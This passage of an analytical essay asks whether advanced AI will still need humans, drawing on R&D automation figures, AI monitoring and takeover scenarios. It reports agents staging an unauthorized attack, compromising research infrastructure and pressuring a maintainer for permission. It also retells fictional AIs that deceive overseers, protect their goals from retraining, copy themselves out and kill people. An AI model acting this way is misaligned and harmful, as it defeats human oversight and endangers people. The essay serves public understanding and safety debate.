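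More accurate AI can therefore leave people worse off in the long run, even though each person benefits from using it. In this model, better ways of pooling what people learn always help. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) instead uses "knowledge collapse" to mean a continuous narrowing of ideas, and its remedy is a greater variety of AI models.

The economists' result is theoretical and assumes that general knowledge comes from people. An AI system that ran its own field trials could add to that knowledge and break the spiral, but it would no longer need the farmers for discoveries. If AI cannot do this, it will keep needing human discoveries while giving people less reason to make them. A developer could pay some people to keep investigating, as AI companies already pay experts, but the farmer's neighbors would benefit only if the developer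 shared the results.

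## What deployed AI systems still need from people

Whether AI will keep needing human discoveries depends above all on whether it can improve its successors without help, because it could then use them to replace people in other work. In 2026 the leading companies began to publish figures on how much of their AI research their own models do. Most of these figures are self-reported. Companies may overstate them to attract customers and investors, or understate them to avoid calls to slow down.

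### What "leading" means at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic introduced its R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale behind the index, which Epoch AI developed. At AL0, AI plays no part in the work. At AL3, it does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, the "leads" level, it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. At AL5, it works with no human involved.

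Anthropic reported that 26% of work was at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4, and none was at AL5. At least 64% was therefore at AL3, which still involved close human direction.

"Leads" overstates AI's role at AL4. A project's leader normally has a say in what the project is, but at AL4 a person chooses the task and oversees the work. Only at AL5 would AI find a problem, decide what to do about it, test a solution and put it to use by itself. Claude could therefore "lead" all of Anthropic's research at AL4 and still depend on people for judgement and permission.

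Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to do the rating. A model may overrate work by models from its own family, and written records miss whatever people settled in conversation. Both errors would exaggerate Claude's share. They explain the rise since February less convincingly, because a steady bias would have inflated the February figure too.

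Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzes about 400,000 customer sessions with Claude Code, a programming agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, people made most decisions about what to do, and Claude made most decisions about how to do it. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did per instruction.

This is good evidence for Anderson's side, because human knowledge made the AI more productive. But a person took part in every session, so we can't tell from them what Claude would have done alone. The need for supervision may also be shrinking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers millions of interactions, found that Claude Code was working for longer without human input.

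### Interventions at OpenAI

OpenAI announced in September that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday in the research organization. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay.

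High-level planning was still a very small fraction of what the agents wrote. Over the six months to July, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

This figure relies on an AI classifier's judgment of whether each task succeeded, and OpenAI left out the uncertain cases. Some interventions may have been small corrections the agent didn't need, or a researcher's change of mind. On the other hand, the figure covers only successes, and some of the failures might have succeeded with more help. It also implies that somewhat less than half of the successful tasks of this length needed no human help after the initial request.

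AI has replaced some of the connections among OpenAI's staff. Several teams used to hold office hours where they helped researchers fix failing experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as researchers turned to coding agents, and one team ended its sessions and moved on to other work. These researchers preferred connecting with a machine over connecting with a colleague, though Anderson may still be right that connections expand intelligence.

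### Two rejected papers

Neither company's figures measure how well an agent would do without the people around it. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* by having an agent work without human help on the central questions of two papers. Researchers had submitted the papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made them public, so the agent could not look up the findings. For each question, the agent, which ran Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI use, more credit for computing power, and full access to the web.

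The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. They rejected both, though the agents had done all the engineering without human help.

| Criterion | Paper on personas | Paper on TabPFN, a model for data in tables |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
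| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

The agents mainly lacked judgement in the sense used earlier, since they could not tell whether an approach was promising or a result was good enough. They proposed directions much like those the human authors had taken, but tested them on small datasets that they had picked by hand or made up, and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

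It is less clear that only people could have supplied that judgement. Kirgis and colleagues had told the agents to send their drafts to AI reviewers. Over dozens of rounds, these reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The agents added caveats and carried on in the same direction. So they had access to much of the criticism a person would have given them, but didn't know when to start again. A human supervisor could have told them to start again, but a better-trained agent might decide to do so on its own.

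Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew they were reading AI-written work and may have favored their own way of answering the question. The marks are low enough that any bias probably didn't change the verdicts, and nearly all the failures recurred in a second run on one of the questions, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software around the model. Still, the results cover only models from the summer of 2026.

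Agents do much better when a program can score their work, as one would expect from the experiments on self-play. Kirgis and colleagues list cases in which agents beat human experts at such tasks, for example at improving the training of small language models. Agents can also improve at these tasks very quickly. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 on a test in which they had to reproduce research results. Fifteen months later, they scored too high for the test to remain useful.

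### How much people slow the work down

METR's investigation at Anthropic is the best outside evidence on AI research in a working company. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that METR accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic employees who used the most capable internal model estimated in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier. Yet the company's models were improving only about 1.9 times as fast as before.

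METR considers the polls very weak evidence. As Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains, employees answered with little effort, and a gain for each person doesn't speed up the whole company equally. In May, METR (2026) had already criticized the sample size and question framing of an earlier Anthropic staff survey, and pointed to its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers.

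But both numbers could be right. Suppose AI speeds up a share f of the work by a factor of s, and the rest takes as long as it always did. The work as a whole then speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

If AI makes half the work 12 times as fast, the work as a whole goes only about 1.8 times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become such a bottleneck at Anthropic. Amdahl's law leaves out computing power, which also limits research, so it illustrates how the two figures could be consistent but doesn't explain them.

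If people must do 10% of the work at their old speed, even infinitely fast AI can't make the whole job more than ten times faster. If their share falls to 1%, the limit rises to a hundred times. As in the economic models, the people who do the last few tasks are therefore extremely valuable until a developer automates those too.

METR's figure of 1.9 measures what people and AI achieve together, or T in the first section. Kirgis and colleagues come closer to measuring S, what AI achieves alone, which they found was close to nothing on open-ended questions. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training new models on its own. But METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

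So the acceleration does not yet show whether AI research could sustain itself without people. Infobae reports that METR found no evidence of major obstacles over the next twelve months in algorithms, computing power or data, but had little confidence in this finding because its understanding had changed several times during the investigation. METR's overall estimate of the speed-up is a factor of 1.3 to 3. The benchmarks may exaggerate the improvement because they cover tasks that are easy to verify, and progress in the years used for comparison may have been unusually slow.

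Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company meets it when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in its stock-market listing filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, thinks it already has.

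METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to KSL, METR also said that the public version of the report understated the acceleration.

All such figures go out of date quickly. As thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report. Its figure for a later model, Haiku 5.5, was 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released. Outsiders who test the public models may therefore find more dependence on people than still exists inside the company.

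### Choosing, guiding and checking in mathematics

Mathematicians choose problems, find ways to attack them and check the results. Computers can now do much of the checking, as they did for Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, but Alpöge still came up with the initial method.

OpenAI's several hundred manuscripts of autumn 2026 suggest a smaller role for people, because nobody could give each one the attention that Alpöge gave to one proof. A person or another AI needs to check the argument in each manuscript that lacks a formal proof.

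A proof checker can establish that a theorem follows from the formal definitions, but readers still have to judge whether those definitions capture what mathematicians had in mind and whether the theorem matters. If AI keeps producing results at this rate, mathematicians' reading time will become the scarce resource. That matters to a company that wants mathematicians to accept its results, but an AI system that needed a theorem only for its own use would have no reason to wait for them.

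### Agents connected to agents

People had no role in the largest recorded example of AI systems connecting on their own initiative. METR reported in August 2026 that the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face incident had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that many had joined the unauthorized attack.

This incident is a problem for the claim that connected intelligence includes humans. Evans and colleagues predict that capable AI will form societies, and these agents did form something like one, but they connected to whatever was useful and within reach, which was other agents. They depended on people to build the models and the computers and to set the original task, but not to take part in the conversation. One incident can't establish that agents will usually leave people out, but it does show that the benefits of connection don't guarantee that people will be included.

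Ordinary work inside AI companies is moving the same way. Mint reports that in August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checks every action before it takes effect, usually within seconds. That month it analyzed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 21,000 in total. Another automatic system checks finished work and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of these reach a human.

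People could not do this monitoring themselves. At one minute per decision, Anthropic would need about 100,000 full-time reviewers. The monitors may well catch more than tired reviewers would, and people still decide what the monitors look for. But even the supervision of AI is now done mostly by machines, and people look at a tiny sample of it.

### People who can refuse

People don't have to understand everything an AI system does in order to stop it. In a case the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August 2026, an AI agent needed a software maintainer's permission to do something and pressured the maintainer to give it, but the maintainer refused.

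Companies can refuse on a much larger scale. On July 20, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, then restored it with more restrictions. The computing power used for reinforcement learning fell sharply. On August 7, the company found preliminary evidence that its new model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities, and limited work on it to more secure environments.

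OpenAI's staff could hold back one model, but most of the computing power this freed went to others. In the following week, according to OpenAI, the computing power allocated to models of Astra's class fell by a further 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. Because those other models already used much more computing power, the increase made up for about 85% of the decline. OpenAI concludes that discussions about the pace of AI should cover what happens to computing power when new controls come in.

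All these refusals depended on somebody noticing a problem in time, and usually only the developer can do so. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organizations work inside the company with access comparable to its employees'. These evaluators could learn much sooner what the company's agents are doing, but access alone would not let them stop it.

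## Written scenarios of sudden and gradual loss of human power

The maintainer and OpenAI's staff could still refuse. Nobody has observed people losing that ability over years, so several authors have written stories about how it might happen.

A scenario is useful because it makes its author fill in steps that an argument can skip. An argument can claim that a large enough lead over people makes takeover feasible without explaining who would repair the power lines the week after. An author who writes the takeover as a story has to decide, and readers can then check whether the answer makes sense.

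Readers cannot tell from a scenario how likely its outcome is. If a story has ten steps, each 80% likely given the earlier ones, the whole story is only about 11% likely, even though each step looks likely and each added detail makes the story feel more real. But the ending may be much more likely than the story, because other routes could lead to it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI compare this with chess, where anyone can predict that a beginner will lose to the best engine even though nobody can predict the moves. The comparison works only if AI will have as large an advantage over people as the engine has over the beginner, which critics dispute.

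Authors who want a probability have to argue for it separately. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. Christiano helped invent the method of training models on human preferences and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He thinks the Hugging Face hack followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. The main differences, which are large, were that the agents did not see people as obstacles to overcome and did not aim at full control.

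### AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about a fictional American company called OpenBrain. In their notes to the story, Kokotajlo and Lifland call it roughly their "mode", or most likely course of events, and say that their median date for human-level AI is somewhat later. The mode and median can differ a lot. If someone gives 2027 a 15% chance, 2028 a 12% chance and every later year less, 2027 is the mode even though, by these odds, human-level AI will probably arrive later. Kokotajlo and Lifland also write that they hope the events in the story never happen.

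At the start, OpenBrain's models need all four things that people can supply. In early 2027, the company pays people to record themselves doing long tasks so that its models can learn from the recordings. According to the notes, this costs $4 billion a year, based on about 20,000 full-time workers paid $100 an hour for 2,000 hours.

Human judgement is harder to replace. By June 2027 most of OpenBrain's staff can no longer contribute anything useful to its research, but the best researchers still can because they have a better sense of which experiments are worth running. Their contribution ends in September, when a model called Agent-4 surpasses every human at AI research.

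People keep the power to refuse for longer, but they use it less and less. Customers are reluctant at first to let AI agents buy things without asking, then get used to small automatic purchases as the agents prove reliable. The story's most capable models are secret, and only about 200 OpenBrain researchers and 50 government officials work with them. Congress and the courts are too slow and too poorly informed to intervene. In October 2027 a whistleblower reveals evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned, and a small committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using it. The story has a different ending for each decision.

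In the first ending, the committee votes to keep going because China is close behind. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals. Agent-5 is so helpful to officials and the public that they give it more and more authority. Both countries set up special zones where AI can build robots and factories without the usual regulations.

Physical work is the last thing the AI needs from people. AI 2027 bases its estimate of the pace of the robot build-up on the American car industry, which makes about a million vehicles a month. If OpenBrain converted a tenth of the car factories, it might make 100,000 robots a month, and in the story, total robot production is heading for a million a month. About 160 million Americans have jobs, so even at a million robots a month, matching them one for one would take more than 13 years. The story's timetable therefore requires robots that build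 further robot factories, or an AI that needs only a small part of the human economy. Both are plausible, since robots can work day and night and a misaligned AI has no use for restaurants or schools.

AI 2027 doesn't give an exact date when people become dispensable, but it falls somewhere between the first converted factories in 2028 and early 2030, when robots have filled the special zones. In this ending, the AI builds around people for a few months after it can do without them, then decides that they are in the way and kills nearly everyone in mid-2030. Afterwards it keeps some engineered, human-like creatures who sit in offices and happily approve of everything it does, unable to refuse it permission.

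In the second ending, the committee votes to stop using Agent-4. Outside researchers help OpenBrain confirm that Agent-4 has been deceiving them, and the company builds new models whose reasoning people can read. These eventually become superintelligent too. They don't need people any more than Agent-5 does, but they obey the committee, and people survive and become very rich. A handful of people hold enormous power over everyone else. Kokotajlo and Lifland found this ending harder to write than the first because they had to reach a good outcome from a bad starting position. The inclusion of both endings doesn't mean they are equally likely.

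In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in its story. The project had expected coding agents to score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the best published scores that summer were about 75%. At a steady 65%, the 29 months between the story's publication and Agent-4 would stretch to about 45, moving Agent-4 from September 2027 to the start of 2029. The delay would give people more time but would not make the ending less dangerous. The grading covers only the early chapters. Nobody can yet grade the predictions about robot factories or check whether a system like Agent-4 would have the goals it has in the story.

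### Sable

Yudkowsky and Soares tell a different story in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their AI, Sable, belongs to a fictional company called Galvanic. While working on hard mathematics problems, Sable realizes that further training might change its goals, and it finds a way to protect them. Later it copies itself onto computers that Galvanic does not control.

Sable now needs nobody's permission, but it has no robots or power stations. It steals and earns money to pay people to do what it cannot. Some of these people know they are working for an AI, while others think they have an ordinary employer. Sable has to hide because people could still switch off the computers it runs on. It also worries that another company will build a rival.

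Sable then causes a pandemic that kills a great many people. It leaves many others alive because it still needs them to run factories and the electricity grid. Short of workers and desperate for treatments, the survivors build robots and give AI more computing power for medical research, unaware that this is what Sable wants. Once its robots can maintain its machines and its research has produced much better technology, Sable no longer needs people, and it uses up the resources they need to live.

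Sable's dependence on people keeps most of them alive for a time, but it gives them no influence because they do not know about it. The technicians in the earlier example could at least threaten to stop work. People can bargain over what they supply only if they know who receives it, which is a good reason to insist that AI systems identify themselves and that developers keep track of every copy.

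The weakest part of the story is the timing of the attack. A pandemic could interrupt the supply of chips and spare parts just when Sable needs them most. Sable would do better to wait for the robots, as the AI in *AI 2027* does, but its fear of a rival gives it a reason to hurry. Without a rival, the takeover inequality from earlier would favor continuing to cooperate, or pretending to.

### Losing power without a takeover

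Both stories depend on an AI that plans against people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose their power even if no AI plotted and AI ability never jumped suddenly.

Kulveit and colleagues start by asking why markets, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people deliberately steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. A second reason, which the researchers think matters more, is that institutions have always needed human work and thought to function, so those that treated people too badly eventually failed. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society has had it.

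For over a century, about 60% of American output has gone to pay for labor, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of demand. A shop stocks coffee because customers have money to buy it, and most customers have money because somebody needs their work. If AI does the work, most of the money no longer goes to workers, and fewer companies have a reason to provide what workers want.

Kulveit and colleagues list several pressures on companies to make this change. AI makes decisions faster, and a company can copy a trained system but not an experienced employee. Companies that employ people must also deal with minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes, which have few equivalents for AI. The expectation of automation adds to the pressure. A student who thinks that AI will soon do accounting has less reason to study it, and a firm has less reason to train her, so companies need the AI sooner.

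Governments depend on people for taxes, consent, and work as soldiers and officials. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to citizens who contribute nothing to its budget. The blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Against Against Handover* that would-be tyrants in a democracy fail because workers and soldiers would turn against them, and that AI can replace both.

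Oil states offer a rough test of the argument about taxes. Many governments funded by oil rather than taxes give their citizens little say, as Kulveit and colleagues would predict. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found its oil in 1969, and it has remained one. Strong institutions can apparently survive a change in where a government gets its money. But Norway's police and army still depend on people, so its example doesn't show whether those institutions could survive if that changed too.

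AI may also change culture by producing much of what people read, watch and listen to, and by providing some of their companionship. Stories and beliefs have so far spread through people, so a belief that ruined everyone who held it would eventually die out. That limit would weaken if AI systems wrote the stories and passed them on to one another. Governments and companies could also use AI to shape what people believe, which would make it harder for people to organize.

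Each loss then makes the others worse. Companies that earn more from AI can spend more on lobbying and advertising, which gets them friendlier laws and a friendlier public, which lets them replace more people. A small calculation shows why this matters. Suppose AI directly removes 10% of people's influence over each of the three systems, and every percentage point lost in one system costs a fraction b of a point in each of the other two. The total loss x in each system is then

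x = 10 + 2bx, so x = 10 / (1 − 2b).

The loss grows from 10% to about 17% if b is 0.2, and to 50% if b is 0.4. If b is 0.5 or above, the formula gives no stable level, and influence keeps falling to zero. Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate anything like b, so their argument shows that a spiral is possible but not how strong it would be.

### From useful colleagues to spectators

The early years of gradual disempowerment would look like the integration that Anderson and Evans hope for. At a freight company, for example, an AI might plan the routes while human dispatchers check them. The dispatchers know which loading docks flood and which customers complain, so the routes are better than either the AI or the dispatchers would produce alone. After a few years, the AI has learned most of this, and the dispatchers approve nearly everything it proposes. A competitor then starts using its AI's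 routes without waiting for dispatchers to approve them, which lets it deliver a day sooner.

The first company must now drop its checks or lose its customers. Nobody there wanted to remove people from decisions, and the AI never asked for control. In a lecture published as OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, Dean Ball, speaking for himself rather than the company, describes the same step on a larger scale. If human involvement only slows a business down, its managers have a powerful reason to give up control. If this happens throughout the economy, he says, markets may come to serve machines at least as much as they serve people.

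People who lose power could still live comfortably. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but control a shrinking share of resources, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Restrepo's model, where total wages stay the same while labor's share of income falls towards zero, illustrates the first. The economy could keep growing while nearly all of its activity goes into computing that no human understands or benefits from. Absolute disempowerment could follow if AI outbids people for land and energy, as in Barnett's model, or if the supply chains people need become unprofitable and nobody maintains them.

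Kulveit and colleagues count even a comfortable version of this loss as an existential catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of humanity's potential, because no one could reverse it. They think it could also end in extinction. They write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it, and that making each AI system do what its developers intend would not be enough. They differ most clearly from *AI 2027* on that last point, which the freight company illustrates, since every AI there did exactly what its owner asked.

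The argument doesn't fully justify its step from whether people are needed to whether they are cared for. Rich countries spend large sums on pensioners, most of whom do no paid work and pay less tax than they did before they retired. But pensioners vote, and the workers who support them expect to grow old themselves. The example shows that people can keep resources without supplying labor as long as they have some political power, but it gives no reason to expect that they would keep those resources after losing that power too.

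### Whether people would fight back

In August 2026, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences published the most detailed criticism of the scenario so far. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes things worse and omit feedback that would counteract it, above all collective action. People who lose their work and status tend to notice, find others in the same position and organize against whoever they hold responsible. Jedlička finds it implausible that society would slide towards catastrophe with hardly any opposition.

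His historical examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm laborers who destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. He sees early signs of similar resistance in hunger strikes against AI companies, attempts to spoil training data, and the American screenwriters' strike of 2023, which won rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing than farm laborers were.

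Jedlička expects conflict rather than an orderly rescue. Employees of AI companies and others who earn their living from the industry could form one political bloc, and people who have lost jobs or freedom to AI another. Countries would also react differently. The European Union protects workers more than the United States does, and the Chinese Communist Party can control how companies use AI, so he doubts that disempowerment would be global. He calls a sufficiently strong reaction a "social singularity", a break in the course of society that is caused by the expectation of superintelligence and could come before the technology does. The reaction to a forecast of doom might then stop it from coming true.

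In the calculation above, resistance adds a term. If every percentage point of lost influence provokes people to win back a fraction r of a point, then

x = 10 / (1 − 2b + r).

When b is 0.4, setting r to 0.5 cuts the loss from 50% to about 14%. In these terms, Jedlička's complaint is that Kulveit and colleagues set r to zero.

They do consider whether people would notice and coordinate, but they answer that every means of resistance is itself under pressure. Voters could ask the state to protect their jobs, for example, but companies that profit from AI would spend some of those profits persuading it not to. This explains why resistance might fail but doesn't describe the struggle. Jedlička also points out that they mostly assume an AI-enhanced security force would suppress any revolt.

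Defenders of the gradual scenario can better reply that r would not stay constant. The screenwriters won because studios could not make films without them. If the studios could have bought equally good scripts from an AI, the strike would have cost them little. Such resistance weakens as people's work becomes less necessary, so it has to come early, while the economy still runs well and many people may see no reason to revolt. Jedlička's own examples also give him little support here, since he accepts that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and the textile machines stayed.

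He also concedes that a failed revolt can strengthen those in power for decades, that a sufficiently advanced AI might foresee unrest and steer around it, and that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before anything interrupted them. His remaining criticism does not show that the opposition would win, but it is still important because a forecast that ignores opposition will be too confident about both the direction and the smoothness of change.

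There is some evidence from inside the industry on each side. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ruxandra Teslo, a writer who has moved to San Francisco, who said after an interview with *The New York Times* that some people building AI want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own. If she is right, competition drives companies as Kulveit and colleagues describe, and a political movement against it would find allies among the engineers.

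### A future in which people keep control

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the premise that all these stories share. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), they expect AI to transform society about as much and as slowly as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing better AI methods, developing useful products, and getting people and organizations to change their habits. Faster progress in laboratories would do little to shorten that last stage. Electric motors, for example, took some forty years to transform factories, because owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers before the motors paid off.

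In the future Narayanan and Kapoor describe, people's main contribution shifts from doing work to deciding what AI should do, watching over it and checking the results. A growing share of jobs consists of this. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that capability matters less than power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. People have become powerful through their tools, and AI is another tool. Developers can limit what a system has access to, build in automatic cut-offs and use simpler programs to monitor it, without first working out how to give it the right goals.

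Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Kulveit and colleagues most directly about competition. They think the market punishes companies that lose control of their AI. Uber gave up developing self-driving cars after one of its test vehicles killed a pedestrian, and General Motors closed its robotaxi business after one of its cars dragged an injured woman along a street, while the more cautious Waymo kept expanding. In the freight example, however, removing the dispatchers' checks caused no accident, and customers got their parcels sooner. The market can be trusted to punish a loss of control that quickly and visibly hurts somebody, but there's much less reason to think it would punish a slow decline in how much people decide.

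Events since April 2025 have partly counted against the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. That prediction looks less safe now that AI rivals the best trained forecasters on some tests. AI agents have also begun to speed up AI research. But the two rejected papers that Kapoor and his colleagues reported fit the essay well, as does the slow spread of AI through ordinary companies.

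In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published an article with several people who wrote *AI 2027* about their points of agreement. They wrote that AI will be a normal technology until it can do nearly everything people can, and that an AI with that ability would not be a normal technology if it arrived in the near future. Their dispute is therefore largely about whether and when such an AI will arrive. If it takes many decades, people will still be needed during that time and will keep most of the bargaining power that comes from being needed.

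### Handing over on purpose

Some people who build AI expect it to rule and think this could turn out well. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, November 11, 2026) opens with a remark by an AI developer at one of the big companies. He told Teslo that once superintelligence exists, he could see no option for humanity other than permanent rule by an AI that is hopefully benevolent. He did not prefer this, but he was more afraid that everyone might die. Teslo found this attitude common in San Francisco, where many regard giving control to a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. She had been there for three weeks and reports conversations, so her essay cannot show what share of developers agree.

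Alexander's essay, to which she replies, distinguishes this view from "successionism", the belief that AI should replace people whatever happens to them. A "handoverist" cares about people and thinks that well-aligned AI would govern them better. He regards the state as a provider of services, and if robots can collect the rubbish more safely than people do, he sees no reason in principle why they shouldn't write the laws.

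Alexander's best argument is about danger rather than efficiency. He argues that once AI replaces workers and soldiers, whoever commands the military AI can seize power, and no arrangement of presidents and generals fully prevents them from seizing it together. He would therefore build AI soldiers that are loyal to democracy and refuse orders to overthrow it. He admits that this already gives AI the final say. He then considers an AI that runs for president, followed by AI delegates, one for each citizen, that vote as the citizen would with more time and knowledge, though citizens could overrule them. In the strongest version, people make sure that a godlike AI is fully aligned and then let it arrange the world as it sees fit.

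Alexander and Kulveit agree that people's power rests on other people needing their work and loyalty. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that human influence should be protected, while Alexander concludes that whatever replaces it should have good values.

Teslo objects that it is unclear how anyone could tell whether an AI is benevolent. This is her strongest point, because an AI that only wants approval can look as helpful during training as a benevolent one. Voters can remove a bad president after a few years, but an AI that controls the army can be removed only with its consent.

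She also asks where most of humanity would give its consent, and what democracy would mean afterwards. These objections hold even if the AI is as good as its makers hope. Alexander's partial answer is that a country could vote to let an AI stand for office. But people who had never voted on it, including everyone not yet born, would live under the result. If a few companies made the decision for everybody, it would count as a takeover under the definition given at the start, even if the AI turned out to be kind. Finally, Teslo raises a worry that goes beyond power. She finds no satisfying account of how people would stay useful to one another in this future, where they are comfortable but nobody depends on them for anything.

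Prominent figures in the industry deny wanting a handover. Axios reported on November 25 that a common view inside Anthropic was that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said that legitimate democratic processes must govern AI. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* quotes both and replies that a democratic process would have started by asking people whether to build such systems at all. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Wang, Meta's AI chief, also rejected a "handover" of society to AI in a November 22 post. He thinks a future with more human agency is possible but probably requires the whole industry to change course.

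Mowshowitz believes the denials but thinks they settle little, because the companies have no other plan. The only better alternative he knows of is not building superintelligence. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, has suggested that people could stay in charge by using trustworthy AI to monitor other AI. According to Mowshowitz, even this would require a limit on the rate of progress, and Barak does not know a good way to set one. If no company can slow down alone, people could hand over control even if no executive wants that to happen.

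The table compares what people contribute in each scenario with who ends up in charge.

| Scenario | What people supply | When that ends | Who holds power |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, first ending | Data, research judgement, permission, factory work | Research in late 2027, physical work by 2030 | A misaligned AI |
| *AI 2027*, second ending | The same at first, then only direction | Direction does not end | A small committee |
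| Sable | Paid or unwitting labor, electricity, chips | When robots can maintain Sable's machines | Sable |
| Gradual disempowerment | Work, taxes, spending, consent | Bit by bit, with no fixed date | Institutions that AI largely runs |
| *AI as Normal Technology* | Control, checking and much of the work | Not for decades, if ever | People, through companies and governments |
| Deliberate handover | Consent, if anyone asks for it | At the handover | An AI that its makers judged benevolent |

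## Forecasts of when AI could do without people

In both *AI 2027* and the story of Sable, the AI keeps at least some people alive until robots can maintain its machines. In January 2026 Cotra proposed forecasting the point at which AI becomes self-sufficient in this way. Under her test, AI qualifies only if the AI systems and their machines could keep making more copies indefinitely after every human had dropped dead.

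The robots would first have to keep the electricity on and repair the buildings that house the chips. For a while the AI systems could run more copies of themselves by making their programs more efficient, but eventually they would need more hardware. Robots would then have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips with lithography machines, and build data centers and power stations. They would also have to build the lithography machines and more robots. Over longer periods, the AI systems would need substitutes for materials that ran short and protection against dangers such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra thinks all this would require science well beyond what people know today.

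An AI system with all the necessary abilities would still not be self-sufficient if people ran the power stations by hand. Cotra doubts that this gap between what AI can do and what it is used for would last more than a couple of years, because she expects AI companies and chipmakers to race to automate their own work. In January, she thought a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten. She also expects a period in which people still do odd jobs throughout the supply chain and nobody knows whether the AI could manage without them.

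An AI system that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would soon lose its own power supply. This gives people some protection from a system that has the goal of staying in operation, but none from one that lacks that goal or makes a catastrophic mistake. People could also survive but lose control. Cotra considers it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep firm control while still relying on people for key physical tasks. The systems could also manipulate or force people into building whatever would make them self-sufficient.

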